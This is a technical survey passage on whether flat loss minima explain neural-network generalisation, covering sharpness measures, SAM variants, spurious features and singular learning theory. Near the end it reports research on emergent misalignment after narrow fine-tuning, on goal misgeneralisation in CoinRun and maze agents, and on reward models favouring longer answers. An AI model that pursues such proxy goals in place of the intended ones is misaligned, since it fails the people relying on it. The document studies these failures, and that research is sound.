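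Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a strong hypothesis and a weak one, and none of their experiments supported either. The strong hypothesis is that sharpness correlates closely with error on new data, which would suggest that it may cause the error. The weak one is that the flattest models do well, even if some sharp ones do too.

### Correlations between sharpness and error

They compared models only within groups that share an architecture and a training set, since changing either would change the loss landscape. One group had 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. The models in another group were first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset. A third group had the original CLIP model and 71 copies fine-tuned (trained further) on ImageNet with different settings.

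Their main measure was adaptive worst-case sharpness, which is unaffected by rescaling the weights. They let every parameter move by up to 0.2% of its own size and recorded the largest rise in the loss. They calculated it with and without the correction for a classifier's confidence described earlier.

To compare sharpness with error, they used Kendall's rank correlation $\tau$, which is the share of model pairs in which the sharper model has the higher error minus the share in which it has the lower error. A value of −0.42 means the sharper model had the lower error in 71% of pairs. If flatter models did better, the correlations in the table would be positive.

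| Models | Confidence correction | ImageNet test set | Artistic renditions | Sketches | Photographs that fool classifiers | ObjectNet (unusual views) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Yes | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| From scratch | No | −0.42 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.41 | −0.45 |
| ImageNet-21k first | Yes | −0.48 | −0.46 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.44 |
| ImageNet-21k first | No | −0.10 | −0.01 | 0.11 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
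| CLIP | Yes | 0.04 | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| CLIP | No | 0.20 | −0.51 | −0.18 | −0.58 | −0.51 |

Results for other versions of sharpness vary and don't consistently support flatness. For the models trained from scratch, average-case sharpness with the confidence correction did best, with a correlation of 0.46 on the ordinary test set and between 0.31 and 0.42 on the four shifted ones. Without the correction, the correlation on the ordinary test set was −0.55. For the models that started from ImageNet-21k, all twelve versions of sharpness correlated negatively with ordinary test error. To choose models by sharpness, a designer would need to know in advance which version to trust.

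The learning rate probably explains the CLIP results. A higher rate leads to flatter minima, but it also moves the parameters further from their original values. CLIP learned its features from a much larger dataset than ImageNet, and those features work better on shifted images, so overwriting them does harm. A network trained from scratch has no such features to lose, and a high learning rate can help it. The same low sharpness can therefore result from a learning rate that helps a network trained from scratch or from one that harms CLIP.

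One test removed this confounder by comparing 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with identical settings except for the random seed. The copies were trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and they were almost equally accurate on ordinary test sentences. But on one part of HANS, a test in which words shared by the two sentences are a misleading cue, their error rates ranged from 45% to 95%. Worst-case sharpness was a poor predictor of error on HANS, with correlations from −0.24 to −0.07 across its three parts.

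Training of large models often stops well before the loss reaches zero, which could distort these measurements. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore trained 200 ResNets and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, flatter ones had lower test error. Across all the ResNets, the correlation between sharpness and test error was only 0.30 with the confidence correction and −0.36 without it. For the transformers, they tried 48 combinations of sharpness definition and radius, and all 48 correlations were negative, from −0.04 to −0.68.

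They also used a very simple network to show that no version of sharpness suits every task. Its output is $x\cdot\beta$, where each weight $\beta_i$ is the product of two parameters. With suitable rescaling and simplified inputs, average-case sharpness at a minimum equals $\sum_i|\beta_i|$ and worst-case sharpness equals $\max_i|\beta_i|$. The weights $(1,0,0,0)$ therefore score 1 on both measures, while $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ scores 2 on average-case sharpness and ½ on worst-case sharpness, so which model is flatter depends on the measure. Average-case sharpness suits tasks where only a few inputs matter, and worst-case sharpness suits tasks where all of them matter about equally. Even with the right measure for the task, the rank correlation with test loss was only about 0.8.

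### Training from the same starting point

A correlation across models trained in different ways cannot show what any one change does. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) ran a more controlled comparison in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*. For each of ten random seeds, they trained a network in six ways, with the same starting weights and data order. One version had no regularisation. The others used SAM, augmentation (random rotations and crops), weight decay (a penalty on large weights), SAM with augmentation, or SAM with weight decay.

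They measured sharpness by the Fisher–Rao norm, Relative Flatness, and the average change in loss over 100 small random movements of the parameters. The table shows average results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For both sharpness measures in the table, higher means sharper. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Corrupted images have faults such as noise or poor contrast.

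| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative Flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.0 | 0.186 | 58.6 | 0.032 | 35 |
| SAM | 79.4 | 0.108 | 66.3 | 0.107 | 75 |
| Weight decay | 72.1 | 0.174 | 58.6 | 0.065 | 60 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2 | 0.096 | 67.1 | 0.127 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 88.6 | 0.077 | 68.8 | 3.94 | 2,903 |
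| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8 | 0.014 | 71.4 | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The plain network was the flattest and had the lowest test accuracy. In all ten seeds, adding SAM to plain training raised all three sharpness measures and improved accuracy, calibration and performance on corrupted images. The augmentation result conflicts with Yoo and Yoon's finding that AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix lead to flatter minima, so the effect of augmentation on sharpness may depend on the kind of augmentation or on the measure.

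Sharpness did not reliably indicate a good model either. Without augmentation, a SAM radius of 0.25 gave the best accuracy, 83.5%, with a Relative Flatness of 4,876 (higher values mean a sharper minimum). Doubling the radius left the network almost as sharp, at 4,156, but accuracy fell to 62.9%. A radius of only 0.0025 flattened the minimum to 22 and raised accuracy by 1.3 points over plain training. On CIFAR-100, weight decay alone raised Relative Flatness from 32 to 137, while accuracy went from 53.0% to 52.1%. Results on TinyImageNet were mixed. SAM raised accuracy there from 50.3% to 53.7% and slightly lowered the only two sharpness measures the experimenters could compute.

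Part of the increase in sharpness may come from lower confidence. For two labels, the curvature of cross-entropy with respect to the score is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. At $p=0.9999$ the curvature is 0.0001, and at $p=0.9$ it is 0.09, or 900 times as high. The plain network had memorised its training images, and its average training loss of about 0.0001 corresponds to a probability of about 99.99%. The network trained with a SAM radius of 0.25 classified only about 93% of its training images correctly. None of the three measures corrects for confidence. This objection weakens the idea that good networks need sharp minima, but it doesn't help the case for flatness, because an overconfident network can score as flat on these measures.

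Mason-Williams and colleagues propose that sharpness reflects how complex a function the network has learned. They have no formal definition of complexity, and they say the causal relation between training method, learned function and sharpness is unresolved.

### Sharp minima that hold real distinctions

Their clearest example has two classes of points on concentric circles. They trained 100 small networks for each of several distances between the circles. Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, yet both the Fisher–Rao norm and Relative Flatness increased as the distance between the circles decreased.

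A one-dimensional classifier suggests why. Suppose its score is $wx-b$ and should be −5 for one class and +5 for the other. If the classes lie at $x=0.5$ and $x=1.5$, the solution is $w=b=10$, and a 1% change in $w$ moves the scores by about 0.1. If they lie at 0.95 and 1.05, the solution is $w=b=100$, and a 1% change in $w$ moves the scores by about 1. Classes that are closer together therefore require more precise parameters, even when the difference between them is real.

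Memorising wrong labels also requires precision. When Mason-Williams and colleagues gave some of the points random labels instead of moving the circles, sharpness again rose, and accuracy on new points fell. Relative Flatness was orders of magnitude higher than when the circles were close together. High sharpness can therefore come from learning noise that a network should have ignored or detail that it was right to learn.

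Fan and colleagues found both kinds of sharp minimum in real image data. They measured the volume of the region around a minimum where the training loss stays low. A larger volume means a flatter minimum. Adding mislabelled images equal to about 3% of the training set noticeably shrank the volume. Adding correctly labelled images also shrank it, but test accuracy rose. When they kept the data the same and varied the batch size, networks with larger volumes did better, as in Keskar and colleagues' experiments. Whether flatness correlates positively or negatively with test accuracy therefore depends on what made the networks differ.

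### Flat minima that fail on new data

The weak hypothesis allows sharp models to generalize well, so only a flat model that generalizes poorly can refute it. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, looked for such models among ReLU networks with one hidden layer, measuring sharpness by the trace of the Hessian. Each input was a list of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1, and its label was the product of the first two.

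If the hidden neurons have no bias terms, every network with the lowest possible trace at zero training loss does well on new data, with an expected error of at most about $d/n$ for $n$ training examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. In an experiment with $d=30$ and $n=100$, SAM found a network that made no errors on new data.

Adding bias terms to the hidden neurons removes this guarantee, because a network can then memorise the training set with one neuron per example, each active on that example alone. This is impossible without biases, since a neuron that is inactive on one input is generally active on the opposite input, and so is active on about half of all inputs. The memorising network outputs zero on every input outside its training set, so with $d=30$ and $n=100$ it fails on all but 100 of about a billion possible inputs.

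The memorising network is as flat as any network that fits the data. Suppose that a single neuron fires on some input, with activation $h$, and that its outgoing weight is $a$, so the output is $ah=\pm1$. Let $x'$ be the input with a 1 appended for the bias. The squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the parameters is

$$h^2+a^2\|x'\|^2\;\ge\;2|ah|\,\|x'\|=2\sqrt{d+1}$$

With squared error, the Hessian trace at zero training loss is twice the average of this quantity over the training examples. The memorising network reaches the lower bound. So does a network that labels every possible input correctly using four neurons, one for each combination of the first two entries. The trace is about 22.3 for both, so it cannot distinguish a network that has learned the rule from one that has only memorised its training examples. In the experiment, SAM found a flatter minimum than gradient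 descent with weight decay but did much worse on new data. Its accuracy started to fall after 4,000 passes through the training set.

A third architecture rescales the hidden activations to a fixed length, which is a simplified form of layer normalisation. Here too, some of the flattest networks memorise and others learn the rule, but SAM surprisingly found one that was almost perfect on new data. Flatness cannot explain why SAM found this network rather than an equally flat one that memorises. SAM's effect on which features a network learns may explain it.

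Schliserman and colleagues obtained their counterexamples in smooth, convex problems, where every minimum has the same training loss and ordinary gradient descent does as well as possible on new data. In their construction, each example includes a list of random zeros and ones, and each entry determines whether one of the model's weights affects the loss. Any given entry is zero in all $n$ examples with probability $2^{-n}$, so if there are $2^n$ entries (about a million for 20 examples), at least one is likely to be zero in every example. The training loss is then flat with respect to the corresponding weight, but the loss on half of all new examples depends on it. The full construction also makes the training loss flat for some distance in the other directions, so a solution that does badly on new data is a flat minimum by a very strict definition.

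They also proved that SAM can end at a sharp minimum even when a flat one exists. For example, suppose a one-parameter loss is zero for $|\theta|\le0.5$ and $\tfrac12(|\theta|-0.5)^2$ elsewhere. Starting from $\theta=1$ with a small learning rate, SAM moves left until it has just crossed 0.5, where the gradient vanishes and it stops. With a radius of 0.2, the worst nearby loss at that point is about 0.02, although it would be zero at the centre of the interval. Gradient descent on the true worst nearby loss would continue to 0.3. SAM stops early because it uses the gradient at the current point to estimate where the worst nearby loss is, and that gradient is zero inside the interval.

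The proofs of poor generalisation assume many more parameters than training examples, and the bounds for the flatness-seeking algorithms also depend on particular choices of step size and radius. In a summary for general readers, Schliserman and colleagues say that their findings "do not mean that flatness is useless".

### Fake flat minima

In domain generalization, SAM usually measures sharpness on the pooled loss of all the training domains. *DGSAM* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "fake flat minima" for points where this pooled loss is flat but each domain's loss is steep. Suppose that near $\theta=0$, one domain's loss is $10\theta$ plus a constant and another's is $-10\theta$ plus a constant. Within a radius of 0.1, each loss can rise by 1, so each has a sharpness of 1. Their sum is constant, so its sharpness is 0.

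They prove that if one minimum has lower pooled sharpness than another, it does not follow that its average sharpness over the domains is lower. If the pooled loss is the average over $K$ domains, the two quantities do satisfy an inequality:

$$S_{\text{pooled}}(\theta)\;\le\;\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}S_k(\theta)$$

On the left side, a single parameter change has to raise the losses of all the domains together, while on the right side each domain gets its own worst change. SAM therefore reduces a lower bound on the average domain sharpness. If the domains' slopes cancel, this bound can reach zero while the average stays high. The Hessian trace doesn't detect the conflict either, because it ignores slopes, but Ballas and Diou's disagreement term measures it. In Opazo's three-point dataset, the same kind of cancellation occurs between individual examples.

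Song and colleagues' method, DGSAM, replaces SAM's single uphill step with a separate step for each training domain, in random order. Each step follows the gradient of one domain's loss, starting where the previous step ended. The method then computes the first domain's gradient again and descends from the original point using all the gradients collected. With $K$ training domains, this takes $K+1$ domain gradients per update instead of SAM's $2K$. On PACS, which has three training domains, an update took about 22% less time than with SAM.

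On DomainNet, the average sharpness over the training domains was 4.79 with SAM and 2.98 with DGSAM. The sharpness on an unseen domain was 70.59 with SAM and 42.46 with DGSAM. With both methods, the loss was over 14 times as sharp on the unseen domain as on the training domains. So although DGSAM made the loss much flatter on the training domains, where designers can measure it, the loss on new data was still very sharp.

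DGSAM averaged 67.2% accuracy over the five DomainBed datasets, compared with 64.5% for SAM and 66.9% for SWAD. Combining DGSAM with SWAD gave 67.8%. DGSAM's accuracy also varied slightly less between hidden domains than SAM's, with a standard deviation of 10.3 points instead of 11.2. Song and colleagues took many of the figures for other methods from earlier papers, so the 0.3-point lead over SWAD is weak evidence that DGSAM is better. The gain over SAM is larger, at 2.7 points, and it came with flatter minima in every training domain.

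That still doesn't show that flatness caused the gain, because DGSAM also responds directly to disagreement between domains. In the example with losses $10\theta$ and $-10\theta$, the pooled gradient is zero, so neither ordinary training nor SAM moves the parameter. In DGSAM, whichever domain goes first contributes two gradients and the other contributes one, so the total is 10 or −10, depending on the random order. The parameter keeps moving until it leaves the region where the domains conflict. Ballas and Diou's SAGE does something similar by adding noise where the domains' gradients disagree.

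### Is flatness necessary?

The best recent evidence for flatness comes from experiments on grokking, in which a network memorises its training data long before it does well on new data. The delay lets experimenters see which properties of the network change when its performance on new data improves. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and Petzka, 2025) compares Relative Flatness with neural collapse, in which a network's internal features form tight, symmetrical clusters, one for each class. Both appeared at about the time the networks began to generalise.

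They then intervened on each property separately. Networks generalised equally well whether training encouraged neural collapse or prevented it. But when they added a penalty that kept networks away from flat solutions, generalisation came late, even with architectures and datasets that do not normally show grokking. They also proved that neural collapse leads to low Relative Flatness under classical assumptions, which explains why collapse and flatness appear together.

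This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experimenters changed the flatness themselves. But the networks did eventually generalise, so the result shows that avoiding flat solutions delays generalisation, not that generalisation is impossible without them. Han and colleagues therefore call flatness "potentially necessary". A penalty against flatness could also slow learning in some other way.

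Other measurements point in the opposite direction. When Fan and colleagues studied grokking in modular arithmetic, the volume of the low-loss region shrank steadily, so by their measure the network moved from a flat minimum to a sharp one. That volume depends on how far all the parameters can move before the training loss passes a threshold, whereas Relative Flatness combines the curvature in one layer with the size of that layer's weights, and lower values mean a flatter minimum. But this difference in measures can't explain all the conflicting results. Mason-Williams and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network trained with augmentation and SAM was far more accurate than the plain one, although its Relative Flatness was over 140 times as high. Low Relative Flatness may accompany good performance among networks trained in the same way, as in Petzka and colleagues' experiments, without being necessary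 for good performance under every training method.

Another defence is that researchers have been using the wrong measure. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, argue that what matters is how unevenly the curvature is spread over different directions. They take the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of a layer's Hessian, divide them by their sum to get fractions $p_i$, and define sharpness as

$$-H_\alpha=-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}$$

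where $H_\alpha$ is the Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly the fractions are spread, and $\alpha$ controls how much weight the largest ones get. Four equal eigenvalues give a sharpness of $-\log 4\approx-1.39$. If all the curvature lies in one direction, the sharpness is 0, the highest possible value.

For networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, this measure correlated more strongly with the gap between training and test loss than the trace, the Fisher–Rao norm or adaptive sharpness did. But the reported correlations use whichever value of $\alpha$ gave the strongest result, which favours the new measure. A rule based on the shape of the eigenvalue distribution predicted the better choice of $\alpha$ in 1,451 of 1,630 cases, so designers could often choose $\alpha$ without using test results.

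A training method based on an approximation of the measure reached 63.3% accuracy on TinyImageNet, compared with 60.7% for SAM and 62.6% for ASAM. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 it beat ASAM by less than a percentage point. All these tests used data from the same source as the training data, so they do not show whether the measure predicts performance under distribution shift.

Rényi sharpness also differs from the original idea of flatness. Multiplying every eigenvalue by 100 leaves it unchanged, even though the loss then rises 100 times as fast when the parameters move. If it predicts performance better than the older measures, that should be attributed to evenly spread curvature, which both flat and sharp minima can have.

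## Can a flat minimum encode the wrong rule?

A flat minimum can encode the wrong rule whenever the right and wrong rules fit the training data equally well. A network that recognises insects by their bodies and one that recognises them by the surrounding foliage may give the same answers on every training photograph. Sharpness depends only on the training loss near a solution, not on which rule the designers intended. One rule may still sit at a flatter minimum, but a small model shows that this can depend on something as arbitrary as a feature's units.

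### Two features that predict the same label

Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1. Each input has an intended feature equal to $y$ and a spurious feature that equals $s\,y$ in training, where $s>0$ is its size. A linear model gives them the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the loss is half the squared error. On the training data,

$$L(w_1,w_2)=\tfrac12(w_1+s\,w_2-1)^2,\qquad H=\begin{pmatrix}1&s\\s&s^2\end{pmatrix}$$

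Every pair of weights with $w_1+s\,w_2=1$ has zero loss, and the Hessian is the same at all of them. Its trace and largest eigenvalue are therefore the same at $(1,0)$, which uses only the intended feature, and $(0,1/s)$, which uses only the spurious one. The worst nearby loss, which SAM is designed to lower, is also the same for both.

Now suppose the spurious feature flips sign at deployment and becomes $-s\,y$. The solution $(1,0)$ still outputs $y$ and keeps zero loss, but $(0,1/s)$ outputs $-y$, which is wrong on every example and gives a loss of 2. The intended feature still equals the label, so the example satisfies the shared-labelling assumption of the *SWAD* theorems, and the failure comes from inputs that never occurred in training.

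Deep networks multiply weights together, which makes the curvature vary between solutions. Write $w_1=a_1b_1$ and $w_2=a_2b_2$. At zero loss, the Hessian trace is

$$a_1^2+b_1^2+s^2(a_2^2+b_2^2)\;\ge\;2|w_1|+2s^2|w_2|$$

with equality when the two factors of each weight have equal size. With balanced factors, the trace is therefore 2 for the intended rule and $2s$ for the spurious one. The flattest solution is spurious when $s$ is below 1 and intended when $s$ is above 1. Recording the spurious feature in centimetres instead of metres would multiply $s$ by 100 and could reverse the ranking, although each rule would make the same predictions as before. If the designers rescale the inputs so that $s=1$, the two rules tie again.

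Ordinary gradient descent from small weights tends toward the opposite solution, because the weight on the larger feature grows faster. If $s=\tfrac12$ and both weights start at 0.0001 with balanced factors, training with a small learning rate ends near $(0.995,\,0.01)$, almost exactly the intended rule. Moving from there along the valley to the flattest point, $(0,2)$, would raise the loss after the sign flip from almost zero to 2. With $s=2$, gradient descent would end near the spurious rule, and moving to the flattest point would correct it.

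Which rule is flatter also depends on the measure. In the original linear model, Relative Flatness is $\|w\|^2$ times the trace. For $s=\tfrac12$, it is 1.25 for the intended rule and 5 for the spurious one, so the intended rule is flatter by this measure, whereas the spurious rule is flatter by the trace of the factored model.

### SAM and neglected features

SAM might still help with spurious features for reasons other than flatness. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, argue that SAM suppresses features the network has already learned well, which gives it a chance to learn others. They compared SAM with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on four image datasets, each with two features that predict the label. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the features are hair colour and gender. Waterbirds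 shows land birds and water birds, mostly against matching backgrounds. The other two datasets combine handwritten digits with CIFAR photographs or with pictures of clothing.

To test how well a network had learned each feature, they trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the outputs of its last internal layer. They balanced the probe's training data so that neither feature predicted the other. The table gives the probes' error rates in percent.

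| Dataset | Easier feature | SGD | SAM | Harder feature | SGD | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour | 10.9 | 8.7 | Gender | 20.9 | 15.1 |
| Waterbirds | Bird type | 11.7 | 7.8 | Background | 21.8 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR and digits | Digit | 0.1 | 0.1 | Photograph | 12.7 | 10.2 |
| Clothing and digits | Digit | 5.8 | 0.3 | Clothing | 11.6 | 10.5 |

SAM lowered the error on the harder feature in all four datasets, though on Waterbirds the reduction was about as large as the variation between runs. Test error on data like the training data changed by less than a percentage point, so an ordinary test would hardly have shown the improvement.

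SAM's uphill step weakens whatever does most to keep the loss low. Suppose the last layer gives two features a weight of 0.5 each, and on a typical example the easy feature contributes a score of 3 towards the right answer and the hard feature a score of 1. An uphill step of length 0.2 reduces the easy feature's weight three times as much as the hard feature's, to about 0.31 and 0.44 respectively. SAM computes its descent gradient at that point, where each feature's update is proportional to its weight, so the easy feature learns at 62% of its usual rate and the hard one at 87%.

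The uphill step also makes the network less confident, so examples it already classified easily count for more in the gradient. Springer and colleagues found that SAM gives extra weight to examples that the hard feature fits badly, even when the easy feature fits them well. In a toy task, they applied the change in learning rates and the change in example weights separately. Each change reduced the error on the hard feature by a similar amount, and the two together matched a simplified version of SAM.

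This helps when ordinary training neglects the intended feature and someone later has data that show which feature to use, as the balanced data for the probes did. Without such data, representing both features better does not determine which one the classifier relies on. In the two-feature model, a solution that relies equally on both has $w_1=\tfrac12$. After the sign flip, the two contributions cancel and the output is zero, so the solution does no better than guessing. On Waterbirds, the harder feature, which SAM helps the network represent, is the background, so this would not help designers who want to identify birds.

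Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, worked out when SAM favours small features, using networks in which each weight is a product of parameters, as in the factored model above. With one parameter per weight, SAM and gradient descent end up pointing in the same direction. With two, and a single training example whose features have sizes $\mu_j$, each weight grows at a rate proportional to

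$$2\mu_j\left(1-\frac{\rho\,\mu_j}{n}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is SAM's radius and $n$ increases with the size of the weights. Suppose the features have sizes 1 and 2 and $\rho=1$. Early in training, with $n=2.5$, the rates are 1.2 and 0.8, so the smaller feature gains ground. By the time $n$ reaches 6, they are 1.7 and 2.7, and the larger feature takes over. If training continues until the loss vanishes, and the weights settle into a fixed direction, SAM favours the same features as gradient descent, so its preference for small features may depend on when training stops. From very small starting weights, SAM's weights can also shrink to zero, and the network learns nothing.

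Moon and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST digits and mapped the influential pixels. SAM put more emphasis on faint and background pixels than gradient descent did. This would help if the digit's strokes were the spurious feature, but it would hurt in the more usual case where the background is spurious.

### Underspecification

The rules that fit the data are rarely as easy to list in realistic networks as in the two-feature model. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models may behave differently once deployed, and the usual test scores provide no basis for choosing between them.

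In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) built a case where the competing rules are known. They trained 270 small transformers to judge whether a string of brackets was acceptable. The "nested" rule requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening one, while the "equal count" rule requires only equal numbers of each. The two rules gave the same answer on every training string because the training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal counts but bad nesting.

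All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the familiar kind. On the omitted kind, most networks fell into three groups. One followed equal count, another followed nesting, and a third, smaller group accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. That last rule wrongly accepts half of the unacceptable training strings, so these networks must have used something else on familiar strings and fallen back on the cruder rule only on unfamiliar ones.

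One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule, while two- and three-layer networks could learn either rule, depending on the settings and the random seed. Weight decay made the equal-count rule more common in one- and three-layer networks but the nesting rule more common in two-layer networks, so a general preference for simple solutions did not consistently favour the same rule. Li and colleagues could often predict a network's rule from its attention patterns on familiar strings alone. These patterns show how strongly the network draws on each position in the string.

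### Basins and generalisation strategies

Networks that follow different rules may also occupy different parts of the loss landscape. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, studied copies of BERT that had learned the sentence task described earlier and differed only in their random seed. The researchers used HANS to identify the copies that relied on word overlap.

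They measured the loss on ordinary test sentences along the straight line between one copy's parameters and another's. Between copies that behaved similarly on HANS, the loss stayed low or rose only a little. Between a copy that relied on word overlap and one that did not, the loss rose much more. The copies fell into two basins, one where they treated a sentence as an unordered collection of words and one where they were sensitive to grammatical structure. Copies deep inside either basin became more firmly attached to it as training went on, so longer training would not have moved them to the other. Copies trained on a separate task, judging whether two questions were paraphrases, divided in a similar way.

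A copy's basin predicted its accuracy on HANS far better than its sharpness did. This fits the weak correlations between sharpness and accuracy that Andriushchenko and colleagues found on the same test. Ordinary test sentences were enough to find the basins, but identifying the one with the better rule required HANS, where the rules give different answers.

These results also imply that weight averaging can improve a network while leaving its rule much the same, because the copies that SWA and SWAD average usually lie in one basin. Juneja and colleagues found that averaging the parameters of two copies that relied on word overlap gave a lower loss on HANS than either copy had, but not consistently higher accuracy.

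Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied chatbots that misbehave on unrelated questions after fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. They varied the learning-rate schedule during fine-tuning, hoping to reach a minimum that fitted the narrow task without the wider misbehaviour. The conference version covers 29 schedules for one model and one task, and none gave a better-behaved model with a similar or lower training loss. There may have been no such minimum within reach, or changing the schedule may have been too weak a way to look for one.

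### Goal misgeneralisation

In reinforcement learning, the competing rules can be goals. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) demonstrated this in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

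When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin away from the end of the level, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, often missing the coin. This differs from reward hacking because the reward was correct throughout. In the training levels, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward, so an agent following either rule would have had the same score.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) introduced simpler versions, including one in which a mouse searches a maze for cheese. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese". Researchers have since used this maze to measure flatness and misgeneralisation together.

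### Measuring flatness and the learned rule together

Most such measurements come from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings compute the same function. It measures flatness with the local learning coefficient, $\lambda$. Near a minimum, the region of parameters whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest value has a volume that shrinks roughly like $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. A lower $\lambda$ means a flatter minimum. For a one-parameter loss $\theta^2$, the region has width $2\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$. For the flatter loss $\theta^4$, $\lambda=\tfrac14$. A bowl that curves upwards in all $d$ directions has $\lambda=d/2$. Smoothly reparameterizing the model leaves $\lambda$ unchanged, which avoids the rescaling problem.

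The theory predicts which minimum a Bayesian learner will favour. Such a learner spreads its belief over all parameter settings and updates it with each example. After $n$ examples, the weight it gives to the region around a minimum with training loss $L$ is roughly proportional to

$$e^{-nL}\,n^{-\lambda}$$

If two rules have the same training loss, the one with the lower $\lambda$ gains a larger share of the posterior as data accumulate, so more data of the same kind would strengthen a preference for a flat but unintended rule. In the factored two-feature model, though, $\lambda$ is ½ at both rules whatever the value of $s$, because the loss curves upwards in only one direction at each. Using $\lambda$ therefore removes the dependence on units but doesn't favour either rule.

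*Math for AI safety* (2026) stresses that this theory applies exactly to Bayesian learning but not directly to stochastic gradient descent. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) notes that the link between the local learning coefficient and performance on new data has so far been supported by experiments but has no theoretical guarantee.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tested the prediction on the bracket task. They estimated how each training string affected $\lambda$ for networks that had learned nesting and for networks that had learned equal count. They then added strings chosen to favor one rule over the other and trained 100 new networks on each version of the data. Every added string had the same label under both rules. The scores below are the average accuracy on strings where the rules disagree, counting the nesting rule's label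 as correct.

| Training data | Average score for nesting |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| With "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

An "almost nested" string is a valid one with two extra closing brackets at the end. Adding such strings raised $\lambda$ for networks that followed nesting and barely changed it for those that followed equal count. All 100 new networks then learned equal count, as the theory predicts.

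The "almost equal" strings, which have one type of bracket in slight excess, were meant to raise $\lambda$ for equal count, but they lowered it for all the networks, and most for those that followed nesting. The balance still moved towards nesting, but not in the way Wang and Murfet had calculated. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of flatness from more direct effects of the added strings, which may, for example, have given the networks more practice at exact counting.

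Designers who already know which rules compete could therefore use flatness to influence which one a network learns. To choose their strings, Wang and Murfet needed networks that followed each rule, and they identified those networks using the strings on which the rules disagree. The same method produced the unintended rule more reliably than the intended one.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory to reinforcement learning and measured $\lambda$ in a maze without inner walls. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of training episodes and at a random position in the rest. They followed 25 agents, which typically passed through three stages:

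| Stage | Behaviour | Average $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

The flattest policies were the ones that ignored the cheese. In place of the loss, the theory uses regret, the shortfall from the best possible average reward. It predicts that a simpler policy can win despite higher regret as long as

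$$\lambda_{\text{complex}}-\lambda_{\text{simple}}\;>\;\frac{n}{\ln n}\,\big(\text{regret}_{\text{simple}}-\text{regret}_{\text{complex}}\big)$$

The gap in $\lambda$ between the second and third stages is about 203. If heading for the corner reduced the average reward by 0.01, an ideal Bayesian learner would still prefer heading there until it had seen roughly 250,000 episodes. If the cheese were always in the corner, the regrets would be equal and the learner would keep that preference however many episodes it saw.

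During the third stage, $\lambda$ gradually fell while the behaviour stayed much the same. A network can therefore become flatter without changing the goal it pursues. Elliott and colleagues suggest that reward models may learn "longer answers are better" for the same reason the mouse at first heads for the corner, if that simple pattern fits the preference data about as well as a more complex account of quality.

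### What breaks the tie

Training examples on which the rules disagree can distinguish the intended rule from the spurious one, which flatness cannot do. Suppose that in the two-feature model the spurious feature has the wrong sign in a fraction $q$ of the training examples. Then only the intended rule, $(1,0)$, has zero training loss, and the spurious rule has a training loss of $2q$.

If $q$ is small, however, training may take a long time to reach the intended rule. With $s=1$, the Hessian's eigenvalues are $2-2q$ and $2q$. For $q=0.01$ these are 1.98 and 0.02, and the smaller one belongs to the direction that leads from the spurious rule to the intended one. Gradient descent converges about a hundred times more slowly in this direction than in the other. The loss is nearly flat in this direction because the data contain little evidence about which rule is right.

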